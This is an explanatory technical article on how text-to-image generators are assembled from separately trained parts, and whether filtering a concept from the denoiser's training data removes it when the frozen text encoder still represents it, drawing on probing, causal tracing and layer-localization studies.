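# Filtering the training data of one component in a generative system whose other components still know the concept

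## How image generators are assembled from separately trained parts

A text-to-image generator takes a written description, called the prompt, and produces a matching picture. Most such generators combine several neural networks that different groups trained at different times and on different data. One network turns the prompt into numbers, a second uses those numbers to turn random noise into a compressed picture, and a third decompresses the picture. A developer who wants the system never to draw some concept, such as nudity, can remove every example of it from the training data. But the developer usually trains only one of the networks and takes the rest ready-made, so the removal affects only that network's data.

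Two parts of Stable Diffusion 2, which the company Stability AI released in November 2022, were trained separately on data from the same web collection. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the company trained the image-generating network from scratch on part of LAION-5B, a public collection of images and captions from the web, after a classifier had screened out explicit pictures at a strict threshold. To read prompts, Stability AI used an existing network, OpenCLIP-ViT/H, without changing it. LAION, the group behind the image collection, had trained this encoder on the English part of LAION-5B, which contains two billion image-caption pairs. *CLIP ViT g 14 laion2B s12B b42K*, LAION's card for a sibling encoder, describes such data as uncurated. As far as the cards disclose, explicit images were not removed from the encoder's training data.

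The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports the reasoning of Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, that an open model must not contain both children and sexual content, so one of them had to be removed. Users also complained that adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski", a game artist, to a prompt no longer had the desired effect, and some suspected that the company had deleted artists' work. Mostaque denied this and blamed the change of text encoder, saying that OpenAI's earlier one had learned from data full of artists and celebrities. This is one executive's diagnosis, not an experimental result. If he was right, changing the encoder was enough to make a style fade from the images. The harder question is whether a concept removed from the image data can survive because the encoder still represents it.

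### From prompt to picture

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) divides a generator of this type into a text encoder, a denoiser and an autoencoder. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) uses the same division.

The prompt goes to the text encoder first. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers that carries what the encoder has learned about the token in its context. What it has learned depends on its own training. CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, learned from images with captions. Its training objective pulls a caption's vector towards the vector of its own image and pushes it away from the vectors of other images. *Espresso* (Das, Duddu and colleagues, 2024) gives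 this objective in full. T5, a language model from Google, learned from text alone.

The denoiser does the drawing. It starts from a grid of random numbers and, over a few dozen steps, repeatedly estimates the noise in the grid and takes some of it away. The text vectors steer each step through a mechanism called cross-attention. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the design behind Stable Diffusion, define it as

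$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \quad Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\; K = W_K\,\tau(y),\; V = W_V\,\tau(y).$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy picture at step $t$, $\varphi(z_t)$ the denoiser's internal description of it, $y$ the prompt, $\tau(y)$ the encoder's vectors and $d$ the length of a query. Each position in the picture yields a query, and each token yields a key and a value. When a query matches a token's key, the softmax (which turns scores into weights that add up to one) gives that token a large weight, so its value contributes strongly to that position. The denoiser learned the three $W$ matrices from its own images and captions, but the vectors $\tau(y)$ come from the separately trained encoder. A denoiser trained without a concept will therefore still receive the vector for the concept's name, and the experiments have to determine how much it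 can do with that vector.

Many newer systems drop the separate cross-attention layers and put text and image vectors into one long sequence. *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison of the options. On DPG-Bench, which tests how well images follow long prompts, a "dual-stream" design with separate weights for text and image vectors scored 86.8, compared with 84.7 for cross-attention. In all of these variants, a separate encoder still produces the text vectors.

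The autoencoder's encoder compresses training images, and its decoder performs the last step of generation, turning the denoiser's result back into pixels. In Stable Diffusion 2, the autoencoder shrinks each side of an image by a factor of eight and keeps four numbers per position, so a 512 × 512 picture becomes a 64 × 64 × 4 grid, with 48 times fewer numbers than the original pixels. Rombach and colleagues intended this stage to remove fine detail that nobody would notice while learning little about what a picture shows, which the denoiser would learn instead.

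Training the denoiser means minimizing one quantity, which in the notation of Rombach and colleagues (slightly simplified) is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\, t,\, \tau(y)) \rVert_2^2\,\right].$$

The training program takes an image $x$ with its caption $y$, compresses the image, picks a random step $t$ and mixes in a matching amount of random noise $\epsilon$. The denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy version and the caption's vectors $\tau(y)$ and predicts the noise. The loss is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over the training set, and each update adjusts the weights $\theta$ slightly to reduce it. Removing a concept from the training data changes only the set of pairs $(x, y)$ in that average and leaves the function $\tau$ the same. Most current systems use a variant called flow matching, in which the network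 predicts a direction from noise towards image instead of the noise, but the pairs and $\tau$ play the same role.

Most systems also amplify the prompt's influence through classifier-free guidance. Training blanks the caption in, say, 10% of cases so that the denoiser also learns to work without one. During generation, the denoiser runs both with and without the caption, and the system combines the two outputs as $w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, \tau(y)) + (1-w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$. Setting $w$ above 1 pushes the picture further in the direction set by the text vectors. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, found that Imagen, their system at Google, depended critically on this step.

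### Why most of the parts stay frozen

Rombach and colleagues originally trained the text encoder and denoiser together. Since then, developers have commonly frozen the text encoder and the autoencoder, keeping their weights unchanged, and trained only the denoiser. One reason, which Creţu and colleagues give, is that training all three from scratch is expensive. Freezing the encoder also lets developers compute all the text vectors in advance, as Saharia and colleagues point out, so even a very large encoder takes up almost no memory or computation while the denoiser trains.

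In *Text-to-Image Generative Modeling Without Language Pretraining*, Chandrasegaran, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put language pretraining at over 80% of the total training computation in representative systems. A developer who also wanted the text encoder to be free of a concept would have to filter the data for this stage, the most computationally intensive one, and repeat it. Developers can also reuse good components that others have released. Black Forest Labs, for example, released the autoencoder of its FLUX.2 image model under the permissive Apache 2.0 license, according to VentureBeat's *Black Forest Labs launches Flux.2 AI image models*.

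The Microsoft Lens Team's *Lens* (2026) describes the extent of this borrowing in a recent system. The team used a classifier to filter sexual and other unsafe images out of its data, then trained one part of the system on the resulting set of about 800 million images.

| Part | What Lens uses | Who trained it | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | GPT-OSS, 20 billion parameters, frozen | OpenAI | Training and generation |
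| Autoencoder | The one from FLUX.2, frozen | Black Forest Labs | Training and generation |
| Denoiser | A transformer, 3.8 billion parameters | Microsoft, on the filtered images | Training and generation |
| Captioner | GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | Before training |
| Prompt rewriter | GPT-5.5 by default | OpenAI | Generation only |

The frozen encoder has about five times as many parameters as the part that Microsoft trained. The team chose it because images followed prompts better and training converged faster than with smaller language models. The encoder also lets Lens accept prompts in Chinese and French, which the captions could not have taught because Microsoft had them all written in English, apart from lettering visible in the pictures. The encoder presumably gives similar vectors to a phrase and its translation, so the denoiser can respond to words that were absent from its training captions.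 This is useful to developers, but it gives anyone relying on a filtered dataset a reason to examine the encoder too.

### From CLIP to language models

The first Stable Diffusion models used CLIP as their text encoder. Imagen used a frozen T5-XXL in 2022, after Saharia and colleagues found that human raters preferred images made with T5-XXL to those made with CLIP in all 11 categories of a demanding set of prompts. They also found that enlarging the text encoder helped more than enlarging the denoiser. In Imagen, they noted the same mismatch that we examine in Stable Diffusion 2. They had removed pornographic images and toxic language from some of Imagen's training data, but its text encoder had learned from uncurated web text, and they gave the encoder's inherited biases as one of their reasons for caution. Stable Diffusion 3 then combined CLIP with T5-XXL, an arrangement that *Generative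 Models* (2026) compares to a committee of experts.

Full language models have since taken over much of this work. FLUX.2, from November 2025, uses Mistral-3, a 24-billion-parameter text-and-image model that Black Forest Labs (2025) advertises as the source of the system's "real world knowledge". Lens, from May 2026, uses GPT-OSS. The i1 model of June 2026 goes against the trend. Zeng and colleagues compared a modern CLIP, several Qwen3 language models and the T5 descendant T5Gemma, and T5Gemma did best. Its 9-billion-parameter version was not clearly better than the 2-billion one, so size alone does not explain the benefit.

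An encoder can even be replaced after training. *The Weight Is Over* (2026) describes a small "translator" that lets a lighter text model replace the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 encoder of FLUX.2-klein, with some loss of quality. A deployed system may therefore use a different encoder from the one its denoiser was trained with.

Image generators may use a frozen, pretrained encoder by convention rather than necessity. Chandrasegaran and colleagues built Halcyon, a single network that learns text and images together from 100 million captioned pictures, with every component trained from scratch. They measured quality by Fréchet distance, a statistical gap between generated and real images where lower is better. The 1.6-billion-parameter Halcyon scored 35.3, against 41.0 for a comparison system with a pretrained Qwen3 encoder, and needed 275 times less training computation. In a separate test,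 a network that started from Qwen3's pretrained weights did no better than the same network started from random weights (47.8 against 46.6). These results are for small pictures, 256 pixels a side, and seem at odds with the gains that Saharia's and Microsoft's teams saw from stronger encoders.

Few systems have taken this route, and it is easy to follow it only partly. The model in *Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion* (2026) learns its own compressed image format instead of using a pretrained autoencoder, but it still uses a pretrained Qwen3 to process prompts. Halcyon also depends on another vision network, though less obviously, because that network computes the perceptual loss used to train Halcyon's image compressor.

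### Parts that act only during training

A perceptual loss compares two images by the activity they cause inside a pretrained vision network, rather than pixel by pixel. The vision network stays frozen, but the differences it is sensitive to shape the weights of the model being trained. Rombach and colleagues trained their autoencoder with such a loss, and denoisers can be trained with one too. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter denoiser with two perceptual losses. One was LPIPS, a standard measure of visual similarity, and the other was based on DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without labels. They also used representation alignment (REPA), which pulls the denoiser's internal features towards those of a pretrained vision encoder.

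Captioning models have a more visible influence, since they supply the words that the denoiser will associate with each picture. GPT-4.1 wrote captions averaging 109 words for Lens. Zeng and colleagues used a Qwen3 vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to caption all 168 million images in their experiments. The pictures may also come from another model. Friedrich and colleagues worked mainly with 7.9 million synthetic images from FLUX models and Midjourney, whose training data they did not control.

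All of these are upstream components, meaning that they were trained earlier and their output feeds or shapes the part now in training. They don't need to ship with the finished product, so a list of the released files may miss them. Experiments are needed to determine whether a concept can pass from them to the part in training.

### Filtering, erasure and filters on a running system

There is no agreed definition of data filtering in either policy or research, as Creţu and colleagues complain, so they supply one. A concept $c$ consists of a property, for instance "is a person less than 18 years old", and a function $L_c$ that returns True for an image that depicts something with that property. Let $D$ be the set of image-caption pairs and $C'$ the concepts to remove. The pairs to discard are

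$$D_{C'} = \{(x,y) \in D : L_c(x) = \text{True for some } c \in C'\},$$

and concept filtering means training on what remains, $D \setminus D_{C'}$. This is an ideal. A real developer has to replace $L_c$ with a detector that makes mistakes.

By their account, a filtering defense involves four choices: which concepts to remove, how to define them, how to detect them, and which building blocks to train from scratch on the remaining data. The last choice is easy to leave unstated, but Stability AI and Microsoft both chose the denoiser.

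Unlike data filtering, concept erasure starts with a model that has already learned the concept. Das and colleagues review several methods. Concept Ablation trains the denoiser further until a prompt for the unwanted concept produces what a harmless prompt would, so that "R2D2" might produce a generic robot. Unified Concept Editing rewrites the weights of the cross-attention layers, where the text vectors enter the denoiser. Erasure takes far less computation than a new training run.

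Prompt filters and output filters do not change the networks. A prompt filter rejects a request before generation. An output filter inspects the finished picture and withholds it, for instance when its CLIP vector lies too close to that of a forbidden phrase. Anyone who has the weights can run the generator without the filters. The term "concept filtering" can be confusing here, because Das and colleagues use it for Espresso, an output filter that checks whether a generated image lies closer to an unacceptable concept or to an acceptable counterpart. Espresso removes nothing from the generator's training data.

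## What it means for a component to encode a concept

Filtering the denoiser's training images leaves the text encoder unchanged. Saying that the encoder still "knows" a filtered concept, such as zebras, can mean four things. The encoder may give the word "zebra" a unique vector. It may place that vector sensibly, nearer to "horse" than to "teapot". A simple classifier may be able to detect from the vector that the prompt is about zebras. Or the rest of the system may use the vector to draw one. A developer who filters images wants to prevent the drawing, and the first three can be true without it.

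Philosophers face a similar problem when they ask what it takes for something inside a system to represent something else. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that are together sufficient: the internal state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behavior related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behavior. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and about the ink available at the printing factory. Nothing the map's owner does depends on the ink, so the map represents only the streets.

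On this account, whether a component encodes a concept depends on the system it is used in. When CLIP matches captions with images, its vector for "zebra" may well represent zebras. When the same vector is given to a denoiser trained without images of zebras, it could carry information that makes no difference to the output, in which case it would not represent zebras in that system.

### Distinct vectors and sensible neighbors

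We can check whether a concept has its own vector by encoding two prompts and comparing the results. Different words can sometimes get the same vectors. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) points out that "housework" and "workhouse" both break into the tokens "house" and "work", so an image model that received only a context-free vector for each token could not tell them apart. But passing the test shows very little, because a program that gave every word a random vector would also pass.

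A denoiser trained on captioned pictures of zebras could work even with a random vector for "zebra", because it could learn to link any distinct vector to the animals in the pictures. Once a developer removes the zebras from its training data, the denoiser can't learn that link, and the vector's position relative to other vectors starts to matter.

Researchers usually measure how close two word vectors are by cosine similarity, $\cos(u,v) = u \cdot v / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They check how well it agrees with human judgments of similarity, but good agreement does not show why two words are close. "Zebra" may lie near "horse" because the animals look alike, or because people write similar sentences about them. It may also lie near "lion", and that closeness would not help in drawing a zebra.

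### Reading a concept off a vector

The standard test of whether vectors contain a concept is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the vectors without changing the original network. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method. Researchers run many inputs through the network, save the vectors, label each input for the property of interest and train the probe to predict the label. If the probe does well on new inputs, the vectors carry information about the property. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a probe for cats, which can show that the concept "cat" is present but not, without further work, that the vectors represent the claim that the cat sat on the mat.

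A probe's high score may reflect its own ability to memorize more than what the vectors encode. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. As a control, they gave each word a random label, which a probe could learn only by memorizing it. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The two scored about the same on the real labels, but the probe with the hidden layer could have got most of its score by memorizing words.

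Text encoders pose a further problem because the concept's name usually appears in the prompt. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) warns that a probe for grammatical category may pick up the identity of the word instead. A probe for zebras could do the same, and its success would then show only that "zebra" has its own vector. It would be more informative to train the probe on prompts that contain the word and test it on descriptions of zebras that don't.

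Even a well-controlled probe can't show whether the network uses the information the probe reads. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense, so tense was useless for the task. A probe could still read tense from one network's vectors with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the training pairs had mixed tenses and 50% for guessing.

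Much of this information came from the word vectors the networks started with, which had been trained earlier on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on their simplest network fell from 83.7% to 60.1%. A component can thus inherit a property that a probe can detect from an earlier component, whether or not its own task needs it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says such information may be "leftover" from earlier processing and never accessed by later computation.

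A failed probe is not conclusive either, since a linear classifier can miss information that the network stores in a non-linear form.

### Changing the vector and watching the output

To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to remove or alter it and see what changes. In language models this has given mixed results. Belinkov describes one study in which researchers removed properties such as parts of speech from a model's vectors. Removing a property with a high probe score did not necessarily make the model's predictions much worse. In another study, using a probe to adjust the vectors made the model better at matching verbs to their subjects. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that deleting a single direction from the vectors does not test whether a model needs a property, because other directions may carry the same information.

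*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) applied causal tracing to image generators. This method damages a word's vector, then restores one layer at a time to see which layer brings the concept back. Spingarn and colleagues tested how much of the encoder's output a denoiser needs. They replaced each word's vector with an average of the vectors the encoder gives the same word, at the same position, in unrelated sentences. This keeps the word's meaning and position but discards the information the encoder added from the rest of the prompt, such as which color goes with which object.

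Averaging the vectors made pictures only modestly worse in three systems with transformer denoisers (Stable Diffusion 3 and two FLUX models). A vision-language model judged pictures from the averaged vectors no worse than the usual ones in about 65% of cases for most models and sets of prompts. It judged the usual pictures no worse than the averaged ones in 70–90% of cases. The loss was much larger for prompts that asked for written words in the picture, where pictures from the averaged vectors were judged no worse in only 24–37% of cases. Averaging failed almost completely in older systems with U-Net denoisers, where that figure was 0.2% for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 4% for SDXL.

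So the vectors contain information about how the words of a prompt relate, and newer denoisers can often do without it. They still rely on the encoder for the meaning of each word, and for a filtered concept with its own name, word meaning matters most. The experiment tested ordinary prompts on finished systems, so it does not show what happens when the denoiser has never seen the thing named.

A positive result also needs careful interpretation. Suppose that replacing the vector for "zebra" with the one for "horse" turns a zebra into a plain horse. This shows that the denoiser responds to the vector, but the look of the stripes may come entirely from the denoiser's weights, with the vector doing little more than determining whether stripes appear.

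### Recognizing a zebra and drawing one

The zebra example comes from *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990), which is about how symbols can mean anything to the system that uses them. Harnad distinguishes discriminating, which is judging how alike two things are, from identifying, which is giving a thing its name. Someone who has learned to identify horses and stripes, and is then told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could identify a zebra the first time they see one.

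Recognition knowledge is the ability to tell a concept apart from others and relate it to them. It differs from rendering knowledge, which is needed to produce the concept's visual form. Many people can tell a zebra from a horse but cannot draw either. A text encoder outputs vectors, not pictures, so by itself it can provide only recognition knowledge. Whether the whole generator can render the concept depends on what the denoiser does with the vectors.

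In a toy example with invented numbers, a generator's encoder gives each word four numbers. A "picture" is three numbers, for the amounts of horse shape, cloth shape and striping. A table of weights $M$ stands in for the denoiser and turns a vector $v$ into the picture $Mv$. The training images show horses, plain cloth and striped cloth, but no zebras or saxophones.

| Word | Encoder's vector | In training images? | Picture drawn (horse, cloth, stripes) |
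|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | (1, 0, 0, 0) | Yes | (1, 0, 0) |
| Plain cloth | (0, 1, 0, 0) | Yes | (0, 1, 0) |
| Striped cloth | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) | Yes | (0, 1, 1) |
| Zebra | (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) | No | (0.8, 0.3, 0.75) |
| Saxophone | (0, 0.28, 0, 0.96) | No | (0, 0.28, 0) |

All the vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching numbers. It is 0.8 between "zebra" and "horse", 0.48 between "zebra" and "striped cloth" and 0 between "zebra" and "plain cloth". If the weights start at zero, training on the three familiar concepts until their pictures come out right gives

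$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1.25 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The horse fixes the first column and plain cloth the second. Striped cloth then fixes the third, which has to supply all of the striping and whatever cloth shape is still missing. For the zebra, the result is

$$Mv = 0.8\,(1, 0, 0) + 0.6\,(0,\, 0.5,\, 1.25) = (0.8,\, 0.3,\, 0.75).$$

The generator draws a striped horse with a trace of cloth, because stripes appeared only on cloth in its training data. This is composition, which means combining parts that appeared separately in training to produce something that never appeared there. The encoder supplied the position of the vector. If it had placed "zebra" at (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0), between "horse" and "plain cloth", the generator would have used the same weights to produce (0.8, 0.6, 0), which is more like a horse under a blanket.

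The saxophone's vector is mostly made up of its fourth number, which is zero for every word in the training captions. In training with squared error, the correction to the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ is proportional to $(Mv - x)_i\, v_j$, where $x$ is the correct picture. When $v_j$ is always zero, training never changes that weight. The generator therefore draws a faint piece of cloth. If the unused weights had started at random values, it would also have drawn a random smudge.

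Yet the encoder does well on every test of its vectors alone. "Saxophone" has its own vector, far from "horse", and a probe could identify it every time by checking whether the fourth number exceeds 0.5. No mixture of horse, cloth and stripes makes a bent brass tube, so better weights would not help either.

Real denoisers are non-linear, so one might ignore the stripes and draw an ordinary horse. They have also learned many shapes, so few concepts will be as foreign to them as the saxophone is to this denoiser. Researchers have to test, for each filtered concept, how much of it the denoiser can assemble from the images that remain.

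### What an encoder can pass on without having seen images

The denoiser receives the prompt only through the encoder's output, and this limits what it can do. Mutual information, which Yetman uses to define what it means to carry information, is $I(X,Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$. Here $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about $X$, and $H(X|Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $Y$ is known. For a prompt $y$, its vectors $\tau(y)$ and the finished picture $x$,

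$$I(y, x) \le I(y, \tau(y)).$$

If two prompts have the same vectors, the denoiser can draw them differently only by chance. This limits what the picture can reflect about the prompt, but not the shapes the denoiser has learned from its own training images.

What the vectors contain depends on how the encoder was trained. According to *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), the T5-XXL encoder learned by filling in missing stretches of text. It could learn from text that zebras resemble horses and have black and white stripes, but it was not trained on pictures. Harnad likens a system that has only symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where every word is defined only by other words. An image generator with a T5 encoder has more than symbols, because its denoiser has linked many words to pictures.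 T5 can supply the relations between those words and one that the denoiser hasn't linked to pictures.

CLIP's text encoder also takes in only text, but it was trained with images, so visual resemblance could influence its vectors. In *On the Difference of BERT-style and CLIP-style Text Encoders*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared CLIP with the text-only encoders BERT and RoBERTa. They measured how well the similarity of two captions' vectors matched human ratings, and how well it predicted whether the captions described the same picture. The best text-only encoder had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the ratings, against 0.69 for the best CLIP encoder. CLIP did better at predicting whether captions shared a picture, scoring 0.45 against 0.44. These differences are small, although the CLIP encoders were smaller models.

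Chen and colleagues then built something close to the toy generator. They trained a single linear map from frozen text vectors to a frozen image decoder that produced faces, using 30,000 captioned portraits. They scored how well the pictures matched their captions. Random vectors scored 22.13, the text-only encoders 22.41 and the CLIP encoders 22.63, while real pictures with their own captions scored 25.21. Both kinds of encoder helped, CLIP more so, but each closed less than a fifth of the gap between random vectors and real pictures. A linear map is evidently a poor substitute for a denoiser trained with the encoder's vectors from the start.

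In full generators, the two kinds of encoder have different strengths. *eDiff-I* (2022) describes a system trained with both. With CLIP vectors alone, it usually got the main object right but was weak at composition and counting. It composed scenes better with T5 vectors alone, but did worse on objects such as particular breeds of dog. This is roughly what we would expect if CLIP's vectors carry more information about appearance and T5's more about relations. Saharia and colleagues compared T5-XXL with CLIP using matching 1-billion-parameter denoisers, and their raters preferred T5-XXL, though it was by far the larger encoder.

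Choosing a text-only encoder would therefore not reliably keep a filtered concept out, because text contains many descriptions of how things look, such as "a horse with black and white stripes" for a zebra. A text-only encoder should be less help with a concept whose appearance people rarely describe, such as a particular person's face.

### A code that the next component never learned to use

The toy saxophone has a real counterpart in language models. A model's tokenizer splits text into tokens and gives each a numbered code. Developers usually build it as a separate component before training the model, often from a smaller and different collection of text. If a token hardly ever appears in the model's own training data, the model has a code for it but never learns what to do with it. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024), named after the notorious token "SolidGoldMagikarp", presents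 a way to find these under-trained tokens, which can make a model produce garbled or invented output.

Land and Bartolo first analyzed each tokenizer, setting aside tokens that ordinary text can never produce, and then looked for signs of poor training in the model's weights. In many models, training adjusts a token's input vector only when the token occurs, while weight decay (a general shrinking of the weights) pulls unused vectors towards zero. An unusually short vector therefore suggests that its token is under-trained. The researchers prompted the model to repeat each of the 2% of tokens that looked most under-trained, and counted a token as confirmed if the model always gave it a probability below 1%. Severely under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1–1% of a model's vocabulary.

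The problem was worse in models that reused another model's tokenizer. GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different text, had 200 confirmed under-trained tokens, compared with 49 for the medium-sized GPT-2. "SolidGoldMagikarp" was confirmed in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer was built from the same dataset used to train the model, had only 10. OLMo, which uses GPT-NeoX's tokenizer but was trained on different data, had 178. The models differ in other ways too, but the pattern suggests that a later component can make little use of a code if it didn't learn what the code means from its own training data.

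A token's code is an arbitrary number with no meaningful neighbors, so a model can't infer anything from the code of a token that was missing from its training data. In a filtered image generator, however, the text encoder's vector for the filtered concept lies near the vectors of related concepts, and the denoiser may have trained on pictures of many of those concepts.

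## Where experiments locate concept knowledge in text-to-image models

Researchers test where a generator stores a concept by changing something inside it and checking whether the concept disappears from its pictures. They have altered the signals between layers, rewritten the text encoder's weights and compared generators with different encoders. Nearly all the denoisers in these experiments had been trained on pictures of the concept, so the results show what each part of an ordinary generator contributes. They apply less directly to a denoiser trained without such pictures.

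### Damaging a prompt and repairing one layer

Causal tracing compares three runs of the same generator on one prompt, such as "a dog in the style of Van Gogh". In the clean run, the generator draws the picture as usual, and the researchers save each layer's activations, the numbers it outputs. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the word vectors for "Van Gogh", and the style disappears. In the restored run, they keep the noise but replace one layer's activations with the saved ones. If the style returns, they call that layer a causal state. They repeat the restored run for every other layer.

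Researchers had already used this method to look for facts in language models when Basu and colleagues applied it to Stable Diffusion in 2023. They restored each of the 70 layers of its U-Net in turn and, separately, the state of each token at each layer of its CLIP text encoder. Their captions covered objects, styles, colors and actions. For style, they combined 80 everyday objects with seven artists or periods, from Monet to the baroque. They scored each layer by its indirect effect, averaged over captions:

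$$\text{AIE} = \left|\,\text{CLIPScore}(x_{\text{restored}}, c) - \text{CLIPScore}(x_{\text{corrupted}}, c)\,\right|.$$

Here $c$ is the original caption, and CLIPScore is the similarity that CLIP assigns to a picture and a caption. A high score means that one layer alone restored much of what the noise had destroyed. The researchers chose the threshold for a high score by asking people to judge pictures from a small set of prompts.

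In the U-Net, many layers could restore the picture, and which layers did so depended on the attribute. The first self-attention layer, where positions in the picture exchange information, restored styles but not objects, colors or actions. A cross-attention layer in the middle of the network restored only actions. The other cross-attention layers had little effect, even though the text vectors enter the network through cross-attention.

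For all four attributes, the text encoder's only causal state was the first self-attention layer at the last token of the damaged subject. Earlier tracing of language models had instead located facts in the middle layers.

Basu and colleagues brought back Van Gogh's style by copying first-layer activations, computed from the intact words "Van Gogh", into a CLIP text encoder whose word vectors had been damaged. This shows that the activations are enough to restore the style when all the later parts work normally. The rest of the encoder and the whole U-Net still had to turn them into brushstrokes, so the experiment doesn't establish that the first layer stores the style, or which of the later parts holds the look of the brushstrokes. The layer's position may also matter. It comes straight after the damaged word vectors, so repairing it gives every later layer nearly intact input.

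In a further test, Basu and colleagues added noise to the entire text embedding rather than to one name. Restoring the saved activations of certain U-Net layers still brought the picture close to the original, so the U-Net could complete the picture without a readable prompt. However, those activations came from a run with an intact prompt, so they could contain information from the text as well as whatever the U-Net had added.

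Whether the text encoder has a single causal state depends on the type of generator. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei et al., 2024) traced several more generators. Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has one OpenCLIP encoder, also had a single causal state. SDXL, which combines two CLIP encoders, did not, and neither did DeepFloyd, which uses T5. The U-Nets varied too. Only about 5% of the layers in SDXL's U-Net were causal, and DeepFloyd's had no strong causal states. The researchers concluded that a single state arises only when a generator uses a single CLIP encoder and no other. Many newer systems, such as FLUX.2 and Lens, use language models instead, so the 2023 finding describes an older design.

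### Withholding the prompt from some layers

Because tracing no longer gave a consistent answer, the 2024 study introduced LocoGen, a method that removes information instead of restoring it. Most cross-attention layers in the U-Net receive the vectors for a prompt such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", while a few adjacent layers receive those for "a house in the style of painting". If Van Gogh's style disappears from the image, those few layers control it. The researchers tried every group of adjacent layers to find the smallest one that removed the style.

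In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two adjacent layers were enough, starting at layer 8 for styles and layer 6 for objects and facts. In SDXL, three to five of the 70 cross-attention layers were enough. DeepFloyd again differed, because the location depended on the prompt. It was layer 6 for "the British Monarch" and layer 12 for "the President of the United States".

These results and the 2023 finding that cross-attention layers matter little can both be correct, because the two methods test different things. Restoring a layer tests whether its signal is sufficient to bring a concept back, while withholding the prompt from a layer tests whether the text entering there is necessary. The name "Van Gogh" may have to enter through two particular layers, with many others turning it into a style.

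Basu and colleagues also looked at OpenJourney, which has a similar architecture to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and was further trained on pictures from Midjourney. Its control layers were in the same places, which they took as a sign that location depends more on the architecture than on the training pictures. If so, finding the layers through which a name takes effect is little evidence of how well the denoiser has learned to draw the thing named.

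### Diffusion transformers

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, extended the approach to three generators with transformer denoisers: PixArt-α with 28 blocks, FLUX with 57 and SANA with 10. They first estimated how much each token of the prompt contributes to each position in the picture. For position $i$ and token $j$ in a given block, the contribution is

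$$\text{cont}_{i,j} = \left\lVert \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{h}_{i,j}\, v^{h}_{j}\, W^{h}_{o} \right\rVert_2 .$$

The sum runs over the block's attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention mechanism. In head $h$, $\text{attn}^h_{i,j}$ is the weight the position gives to the token, $v^h_j$ is the token's value, and $W^h_o$ is the matrix that adds the result to the picture's vectors. A token contributes a lot when it has both a large weight and a value that changes the picture.

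Zarei and colleagues averaged these contributions over positions, prompts and random starting points, then ranked the blocks. To check the ranking, they gave the highest-ranked blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character walking through a desert", while the other blocks still received "the Batman walking through a desert". A vision-language model judged whether Batman was in the picture. Their test set contained 1,108 artistic styles and smaller numbers of celebrities, copyrighted characters, landmarks, animals and unsafe subjects.

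Some concepts depended on far fewer blocks than others. In PixArt-α, withholding the artist's name from four blocks removed the style for about 80% of artists. Removing Picasso's style typically took six to eight blocks, and removing Van Gogh's took about twelve. In FLUX, copyrighted characters, places and celebrities were easier to remove than animals. A developer who can block one name at a few points can't assume the same will work for another name, even in the same generator.

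They then used the ranking to remove artistic styles from PixArt-α by retraining only the denoiser's five highest-ranked blocks. This worked about as well as retraining all 28 and did less damage to other concepts. Editing a small part of the denoiser can therefore remove a style without changing the text encoder.

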